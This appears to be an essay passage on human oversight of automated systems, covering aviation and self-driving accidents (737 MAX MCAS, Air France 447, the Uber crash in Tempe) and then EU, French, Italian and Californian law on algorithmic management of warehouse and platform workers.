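On Airbus airliners since the A320 of the 1980s, the pilot's stick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers will not let the pilot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or stall it (lose lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle), however far she moves the stick. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes this as the autopilot's decisions trumping the pilot's, but the limits also apply when the autopilot is off and the pilot is flying by hand.

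Boeing has traditionally preferred soft limits. On its 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who uses enough force can bank more steeply.

The case for hard limits is that people make mistakes under pressure. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull an Airbus stick all the way back and get about the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage. With soft limits, the frightened pilot has to judge for herself how hard she can pull without stalling.

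The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and exceeding a limit is sometimes safer than obeying it. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a dive of about 30,000 feet by putting the aircraft under about five times the force of gravity, roughly twice its design limit. The dive damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. However, a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive, which began when the aircraft rolled over while the crew were preoccupied with a failed engine.

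Hard limits also depend on sensors. In 2008, false data from one faulty unit led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down twice, which injured more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

When Airbus computers detect that data are missing, they remove some of the limits on what pilots can make the aircraft do. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Two design features made recovery harder. The pilots' sticks were not linked, so when one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, neither could feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the wings' angle to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. The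 warning then came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall.

The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the ice started the chain of events but the crew's responses led to the crash. They also found that the failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem. Two of the three pilots had flown mostly Airbus aircraft, so fading or undeveloped manual skill may have contributed.

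### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Software on Boeing's 737 MAX repeatedly undid what pilots had just done, despite the company's preference for soft limits. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wings and the air. It relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

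Pilots had three ways to resist it:

- They could pull back on the control column. On earlier 737s this also stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS.
- They could press the trim switches on the control wheel, which stopped or reversed the movement. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.
- They could flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor, and then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

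In October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain flipped the cutout switches, put them back, saw the problem return almost at once and flipped them again. He then trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta safely. But the crew's report left out the continuous stall warning and their use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn how the previous one had solved the problem.

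That crew took off the following morning as Lion Air flight 610. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives this sequence:

| Time after the call to lift the nose | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall |
| 11 seconds | The first officer reports that the two airspeed displays disagree |
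| 39 seconds | He reports that the altitude displays disagree |
| 55 seconds | He asks air traffic control how high the aircraft is |
| 1 minute 4 seconds | The captain asks him to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed; he does not respond |
| 2 minutes | The flaps finish retracting, and MCAS pushes the nose down for ten seconds |
| 2 minutes 11 seconds | The pilots trim the nose up for five seconds, which undoes about two-fifths of the movement |

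The pilots had spent two minutes dealing with other symptoms of the same bad sensor when MCAS first acted. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, but retracted them again. A pilot who knew about MCAS could have left the flaps out, but these pilots had no reason to because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned it.

Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, when they did not trim back far enough. All 189 people on board died. KNKT concluded that the design and certification of MCAS had been inadequate. According to a summary by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, KNKT also criticised the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, and noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in their training.

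Boeing had considered that MCAS might operate when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing expected pilots to recognise the stabiliser movement readily and respond at once. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without the shaking column and conflicting displays that a bad sensor would also cause. The test pilots therefore faced a much simpler problem than the Lion Air crew. US guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions about pilots, so the regulator shares responsibility for the gap.

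Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 is a harder case, because MCAS was publicly known by then. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered changes to the flight manual that required pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the captain's angle-of-attack sensor began reading about 59 degrees higher than the other. The NTSB thinks a bird probably hit it. The automated system MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, and five seconds later MCAS pushed again. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the instructions required. But the nose was still too low, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. According to the Ethiopian preliminary report, the first officer tried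 to trim by hand and said it was not working.

The recorder shows that the electric trim made two brief nose-up movements about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. That also restored power to MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about what to conclude. Ethiopia's final report named only MCAS in its probable cause, and the American and French agencies took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments, Flightradar24 reports. The NTSB argued that the existing procedures would have allowed the crew to recover. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots the new instructions but had not required formal training.

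The NTSB is probably right that a well-managed crew could have recovered, since the crew on the earlier Lion Air flight did so without having heard of MCAS. But when a design relies on crews responding well to a rare and confusing failure, sometimes they won't. Three crews faced a bad sensor, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. They had formal authority over the aircraft throughout, and the controls to exercise it, but not enough information or time to use those controls reliably.

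Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Boeing also revised its manuals and training. The redesign returned MCAS to Boeing's tradition of letting pilots overpower the automation. The NTSB wanted the FAA to go further and require manufacturers to test how pilots respond to all the alerts a failure can cause. It also wanted the FAA to require cockpit systems that tell pilots which action to take first.

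### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which she could do at any moment by braking or steering. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

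NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps reclassifying her, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and discards her earlier movements at each change |
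| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the car begins a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. By a rough estimate, a car that slowed at Uber's maximum permitted rate for the whole 1.2 seconds would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. This estimate leaves out the time brakes take to build up force and the limit Uber's software placed on how quickly they could do so.

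The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the systems might send the brakes conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a test on a closed track, the Volvo also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

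Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Vasquez had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The investigation also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at drivers. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year, so Uber had good reason to expect this kind of inattention. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound an alert when a driver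 looks away, kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay.

The Arizona prosecutor Polk (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, in a letter that gave no detailed reasons. Other prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the television show played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee. The prosecutor in her case replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

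### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology instead.

One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that operators needed to know, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters. Elish thinks operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design. By contrast, when a radiation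 machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public heard about it only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The Tempe crash fits the concept only partly. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although managers at Uber had decided to remove her colleague, turn off the Volvo's automatic braking and delay the software's response. But she had more than slight control of the car, because she had a working brake pedal, knew that the car could fail and would have had time to stop if she had been watching. She deserved some of the blame, and the concept is more useful here for explaining how blaming her drew attention away from everyone else's responsibility.

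The 737 MAX crashes also show that the person closest to an accident does not always get most of the blame. The pilots were dead and easy to blame, but Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators made the design of MCAS central to their findings.

Blame can shift in the same way without an accident, for example when a stopped conveyor causes a shortfall and an Amazon picker has to explain it.

### When machines should take control

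Fighter aircraft provide strong evidence against always letting a person overrule the machine, even though these cases could suggest doing so. Pilots in tight turns sometimes black out because the force drains blood from their heads, and a warning doesn't help them while they are unconscious. Others fly into the ground while concentrating on a target.

Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had blacked out over Arizona and was diving at more than 600 knots while his instructor shouted at him to recover. By the early 2020s it had saved more than ten pilots.

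The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system worried, as Uber did, that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They made the system wait until almost the last moment at which it could still save the aircraft, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. It then acts by itself, whereas Uber's software left the last second to the driver. The pilot can still cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick. Unlike the original MCAS, the system intervenes briefly and rarely, and its pilots know that it exists.

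Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. The company did the analysis itself, but the sample is large and the difference is too big to dismiss. The result counts strongly against the idea that a car is safer with a person ready to take over, particularly since Vasquez was in that position.

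People can have real authority over a fleet of driverless cars by deciding where it may drive, even if no one could usefully supervise each car. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. The decision to stop freeway rides did not require anyone to react within a second.

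### What a person needs to take control

The accidents suggest five conditions that make authority usable in an emergency:

| Condition | What it means | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A signal that the person must act now | In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Information | Knowing what the system is doing and how to stop it | Lion Air's pilots had never been told about MCAS |
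| Time | Long enough to understand the problem and respond | Vasquez had about one second after she looked up |
| A working control | A control that overrules the system and keeps it overruled | MCAS restarted five seconds after pilots released the trim switches |
| Practice | Having done it before in realistic conditions | Ethiopian pilots had written instructions but no formal training |

A person usually needs all five conditions at once. If each were present in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would be present in only 59%. But the conditions affect one another. Practice reduces the time a pilot needs, and a flood of alarms can give her ample warning while making it harder to understand what is wrong. When a designer can't provide these conditions, as when the pilot is unconscious, the case for letting the machine act is strong.

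A warehouse can easily meet most of these conditions, because software can hold an assignment until a picker answers. But a picker also needs to be able to refuse without being punished. That condition is less prominent in these accidents, because a pilot who is about to crash has a strong reason to overrule the computer even if punishment might follow.

Investigations are a poor guide to how often people or machines are right, because they nearly always start with a failure. If automation prevents twenty crashes and causes two, the accident files will contain only the two. Successful human interventions are left out in the same way. Investigators examined the Lion Air captain's use of the cutout switches closely only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Airlines could get a fairer count by searching data from ordinary flights for moments when pilots and computers moved the controls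 in opposite directions, then checking which was right.

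## Legal duties of human oversight and their enforcement

Employers who don't expect anyone to overrule their software have little reason to give supervisors the time or training to do it. Several laws now give employers a reason, or soon will. Most of these laws help supervisors who watch the software or workers who want to contest a decision. Few restrict the targets the software enforces, and none of those below gives order pickers a say in which item they collect next.

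### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts heavy duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops such a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must allow the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
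- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

The overseer therefore gets formal authority and some of the information he needs to use it. The weakest requirement is awareness of automation bias. A provider could probably meet it with a warning in the manual, but in Skitka's experiment even teaching students about automation bias prevented only some of the errors it causes.

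Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The employer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. Under Article 86, a worker seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation.

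The word "authority" rules out an overseer who is only allowed to watch. But the Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person oversees. A supervisor with a stop button and 2,000 assignments an hour may have the required authority and still be unable to look into more than a handful of them. A court might, however, interpret "support" to include enough time for review.

The Act also lets the employer choose the overseer. In a warehouse this would normally be the shift supervisor, so the scanner design could comply fully even if the picker could not refuse anything.

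### Which warehouse software is high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. For people already in a job, it covers AI that makes decisions about promotion, dismissal or terms of work, that monitors and evaluates performance, or that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Software that only follows rules written by people generally isn't AI under the Act.

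Oddly, the warehouse design that takes more account of the worker may therefore carry the heavier duties. A menu that uses AI to offer top-shelf orders to tall pickers allocates tasks by personal traits, so it is probably high-risk. A scanner that sends each item to whoever is nearest may not be high-risk on the basis of allocation alone. The scanner would probably come under the Act anyway if the same AI also evaluated the pickers' speed, but an employer could use a separate, simpler program for that.

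Employers do not have to comply with any of these high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and systems already on the market by then can get a grace period. The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, already applies.

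### Decisions that a machine takes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person has a right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

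Dismissing a worker clearly counts as serious, while choosing a picker's next item almost certainly doesn't. Assigning a picker unusually heavy orders for a month is a doubtful case.

Courts have not always accepted that having somebody click "approve" is enough to escape a rule on decisions based "solely" on automation. In 2023 Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud, but the court found that the staff's role was hardly more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Both courts considered whether people had real authority and not just formal authority, which is more than the wording of Article 14 clearly requires.

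Data protection authorities have enforced these rights too. Italy's authority, Garante Privacy, opened a case on the food-delivery company Foodinho after the platform disconnected the account of a rider who had died. Its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) fined the company €5 million, partly because riders had no adequate way to get a person to reconsider an automated decision. The right may become narrower, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead.

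### Human review for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through platforms such as Uber, but not ordinary warehouse employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain and review important decisions, and it has to reply within two weeks.

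The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems and to give them the authority to override automated decisions. It protects these overseers from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. A stop button can't help an overseer whose manager discourages or forbids overrides, as some managers did in Poland's employment offices.

At least every two years, platforms must evaluate with workers' representatives how their systems' decisions affect people. They must not use these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on platform workers. This ban could limit work targets, but somebody has to decide how much pressure is undue.

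### Laws about the quota itself

California's AB 701, in force since 2022, applies to large warehouses and barely mentions oversight. Employers must give each worker a written description of any quota she must meet. They may not enforce a quota that stops her from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or following safety laws. She can request the last 90 days of data on her speed, and if her employer punishes her within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws.

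Under AB 701, an employer breaks the law by enforcing a target that leaves a worker no time to go to the toilet, whether or not anyone reviewed her record. The law sets no maximum number of items an hour, though, so an employer can still demand a tiring pace.

An employer can also dispute that it has a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, saying it had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged workers over a long period and in relation to the whole site's performance. But a worker who risks discipline for being slower than her colleagues still has a target. That target rises whenever they speed up, so it is harder for her to know and for an inspector to check.

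| Law | Position in December 2026 | Protects the person affected | Empowers the supervisor | Limits the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies to employment systems from December 2027 | A little: notice, and an explanation under Article 86 | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Yes, for serious decisions | Indirectly, since real human involvement takes a decision outside the rule | No |
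| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws has just passed | Yes: explanation and review | Yes, with protection from reprisals | Perhaps, through "undue pressure" |
| California's AB 701 | In force | Yes: she can see the quota and her own data | No | Yes, where it conflicts with breaks or safety |

Legislators have proposed extending some of these protections to all workers. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management that would let only people make decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes in pay. The Commission does not have to comply. It had planned a Quality Jobs Act for the end of 2026 and was consulting unions and employers on whether to include algorithmic management.

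California legislators passed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7) in 2025, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. Separate California privacy rules, with duties that begin in January 2027, define human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so someone who only clicks "approve" would not qualify.

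### Amazon's scanners in France

The best-known enforcement case about warehouse software concerns what the employer may measure, and not who may override it. In December 2023 the French data protection authority (CNIL) fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that the company calculated from each worker's scanner:

| Indicator | What it flagged, according to the CNIL |
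|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | A scanner inactive for between one and ten minutes |

The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every interruption, however short. It also considered keeping all the data and statistics on each worker for 31 days excessive. In its view, supervisors could use live data to help a worker or move her to another task, and weekly totals would be enough for training and appraisals.

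Amazon appealed and called the findings "factually incorrect" (Reuters, *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*). It also said it would switch off the "stow machine gun" indicator and raise the idle threshold from 10 to 30 minutes (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Employee monitoring*, 2024).

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found all three indicators lawful but agreed that Amazon had kept them too long, and reduced the fine to €15 million (ACA-Europe, *Flash 1 2026*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court reasoned that the 1.25-second indicator was meant to catch mistakes and did not force anyone to work faster, and that the idle indicator ignored short pauses. The court also described the latency indicator more narrowly than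 the CNIL had, as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks, which made it look much less intrusive.

The court's point about the first indicator is convincing because a worker can avoid the flag by slowing down. Its view of idle time is more debatable, because a worker whose scanner is inactive for eleven minutes may still have to explain herself to someone who can discipline her. The ruling apparently leaves Amazon free to return to the ten-minute threshold.

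The case took six years from the first inspections to the final ruling and gave workers no power to refuse a task. The CNIL had not objected to Amazon's high performance targets and had accepted that they could justify the scanner system. But limits on data can still affect authority in practice, because a manager who can see only weekly totals has less control over how a picker spends a particular ten minutes.

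Deleting data can also hurt the picker, who may need the detailed record to get a mistake corrected. The French court thought 31 days was too long for Amazon to keep all its indicators, while California lets a worker ask for 90 days of her own data. An employer could satisfy both concerns by giving each worker a copy of her detailed record and letting managers see only totals unless she contests something in it.

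### Amazon's notes on workers in Italy

The Italian authority's 2026 order concerns a system that had a human in the loop. Inspectors spent four days in February at Amazon's warehouse in Passo Corese, near Rome, which has about 1,822 employees. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) describes a platform that prompted managers to interview workers, for example after an unplanned absence. Managers then typed notes about the conversation into a free-text field.

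The platform chose some of the workers with the Bradford Factor, a score that gives extra weight to short, frequent absences. The usual formula is

B = S² × D

where S is the number of separate absences and D is the total number of days. Someone who misses ten days in a row scores 10, while someone who misses ten single days scores 1,000. This may identify people who skip work, but it also picks out someone with a chronic illness that flares up often.

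The notes recorded medical conditions, family illnesses, hobbies and strikes. One manager wrote "behaviour needs to be monitored" about an employee who had often gone on strike. Amazon's policy was to keep the notes throughout a worker's employment and for up to ten years afterwards. The site's operations managers could read the records of everyone who worked there.

Software triggered some of these conversations, but managers wrote the notes. They had the discretion that oversight laws are meant to secure, and some used it to record information that Italian law forbids employers to collect. Human involvement protects workers only if there are also limits on what the humans may do.

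The authority ordered Amazon to stop using notes of this kind immediately and to confirm within seven days that it had checked every site where it used the platform. It also stopped the use of four cameras near toilets and break areas. It did not impose a fine in this urgent order, and it left further decisions until the end of its investigation. The order did not stop Amazon from using the software to tell managers whom to interview. Amazon replied that it was examining the measure "with the utmost attention", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026).

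### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight requirements can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policymakers allow governments to use algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
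2. This protects the public only if the person can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. Experiments show that people often can't. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and do not reliably improve when the algorithm explains itself.
4. The requirement therefore often fails to protect people, but it reassures them. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the human who checks it.
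5. When the system does harm, the overseer is the obvious person to blame, although managers and vendors chose the system (a moral crumple zone).

He concludes that laws should stop treating human oversight as a remedy for an algorithm's faults. Some people who work on the AI Act have similar worries. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight "as a panacea".

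The argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise is well supported for people who check a stream of outputs with no more information than the machine has, such as the testers who supervised Anthropic's coding agent. It is too strong as a general rule, though, because the car-parts merchants raised profits when they overruled software about new products. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in saying that there is no evidence that oversight works. Oversight works under some conditions, and a law could require an employer to show that those conditions are met.

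Green's alternative would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse to approve the system. This moves the burden from the person overseeing the algorithm to the agency that wants to use it.

A warehouse does not answer to voters, so a labour inspectorate or a works council (an elected body that represents employees) would have to review whether its human oversight works. The employer might have to run a trial with 50 deliberately faulty assignments, such as loads that are too heavy, and show how many its supervisors caught while working at normal speed. If they caught only five, the employer could not then list supervision as its safeguard against overloading.

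The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they are sold, but it generally lets providers of employment software do the assessment themselves. Most private employers also don't have to carry out the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights that the Act requires of public bodies.

### What an appeal adds

One objection to relying on prior approval is that it concerns how a system will perform on average, while a worker wants someone to hear what happened to her. No test before approval would have revealed that one Amazon worker's scanner would record an hour of her work as a break. She needed a manager who would listen and could correct the record. Someone also has to answer for the result, even if the system was approved two years earlier.

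Much of Green's evidence is about people who check outputs routinely. Appeals differ because workers bring the reviewer information the software lacked, and the decisions they contest are more likely to be wrong. The earlier veto calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose software issues 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are undeserved, and half of the workers with undeserved warnings appeal, as do 5% of the others. As before, the supervisor spots 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions.

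| | Supervisor checks every warning | Supervisor checks only appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings checked | 1,000 | 59 |
| Undeserved warnings cancelled | 12 | 6 |
| Deserved warnings cancelled | 49 | About 2 |
| Errors at the end | 57 | About 16 |

With appeals, the supervisor reduces the number of errors to slightly below the original 20, instead of greatly increasing it. He also has about seventeen times as long for each case, and could use that time to catch more than 60% of the errors.

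But the appeal system leaves 14 workers with an undeserved warning, compared with 8 if he checks everyone. Checking everyone is better if an undeserved warning does more than about eight times as much harm as letting off someone who deserved one. A wrongful dismissal may well be that harmful by comparison, which is a good reason for the Platform Work Directive to require a human decision on every dismissal. An undeserved reminder to scan faster is much less likely to be.

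The calculation also assumes that people will appeal. If workers fear that complaining will count against them, the supervisor will see few of the wrong decisions and may conclude that the software makes hardly any. AB 701 contains little about overseers, but its presumption of retaliation helps by protecting workers who complain.

### Bargaining over the software

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but collective bargaining can change the rule that produced it. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. This gives the council formal authority over part of the design, and it can hire experts at the employer's expense to explain an AI system. Workers elsewhere in Europe often have only a right to be informed or consulted,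 though Italian employers generally need either a union agreement or official permission for equipment that allows remote monitoring.

In July 2026 Amazon signed national agreements of this kind with three transport unions, covering its 57 Italian sites. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Amazon* reports that the agreements exclude camera images from disciplinary cases. The unions called them the first national collective agreements Amazon had signed anywhere.

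Three more agreements followed in December, covering about 14,000 workers. They ban the profiling of workers and set rules for the use of technology, according to il Giornale's *Da Amazon premi fino a 1.200 euro. E accordo sull'IA* (2026). Amazon said the agreements provide a shared framework for tools that organise work and balance flows between departments and workstations. In Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Amazon Italia*, leaders of the UIL union confederation welcome that the agreements specify what AI may not do in organising work, but say full protection for workers is still a long way off.

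How much a ban on profiling would change depends on how the text defines profiling. If the ban covers scores such as the Bradford Factor, it would restrict how managers choose whom to interview, which the data protection order did not. If it covers only sensitive traits, managers could keep comparing individual pick rates. A very broad ban might also prevent software from assigning lighter orders to a picker with a bad back, so workers may want an exception for data they choose to provide.

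The December agreements also show how a union can influence what a measure counts. They introduce an annual bonus, worth up to €1,100 in 2027, that depends partly on attendance. The unions secured a rule that absences for cancer treatment, hospital stays, parental leave and several other reasons count as attendance. A plain Bradford calculation would count all of these against the worker. Unions and employers could also negotiate whether walking to another department counts as idle time, or how much extra time a picker gets for a heavy order.

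Bargaining also has weaknesses. Many warehouse workers have no union, and agency workers may have little influence where there is one. A union may accept a faster pace in return for higher pay, which suits younger pickers better than older ones. An agreement can be out of date within months if the employer changes the weight the software gives to speed, so the union needs to know about such changes and be able to reopen negotiations. A data shop steward like the one at Kongsberg would also need access to the software's settings, because the employer can set a new target without installing new equipment.
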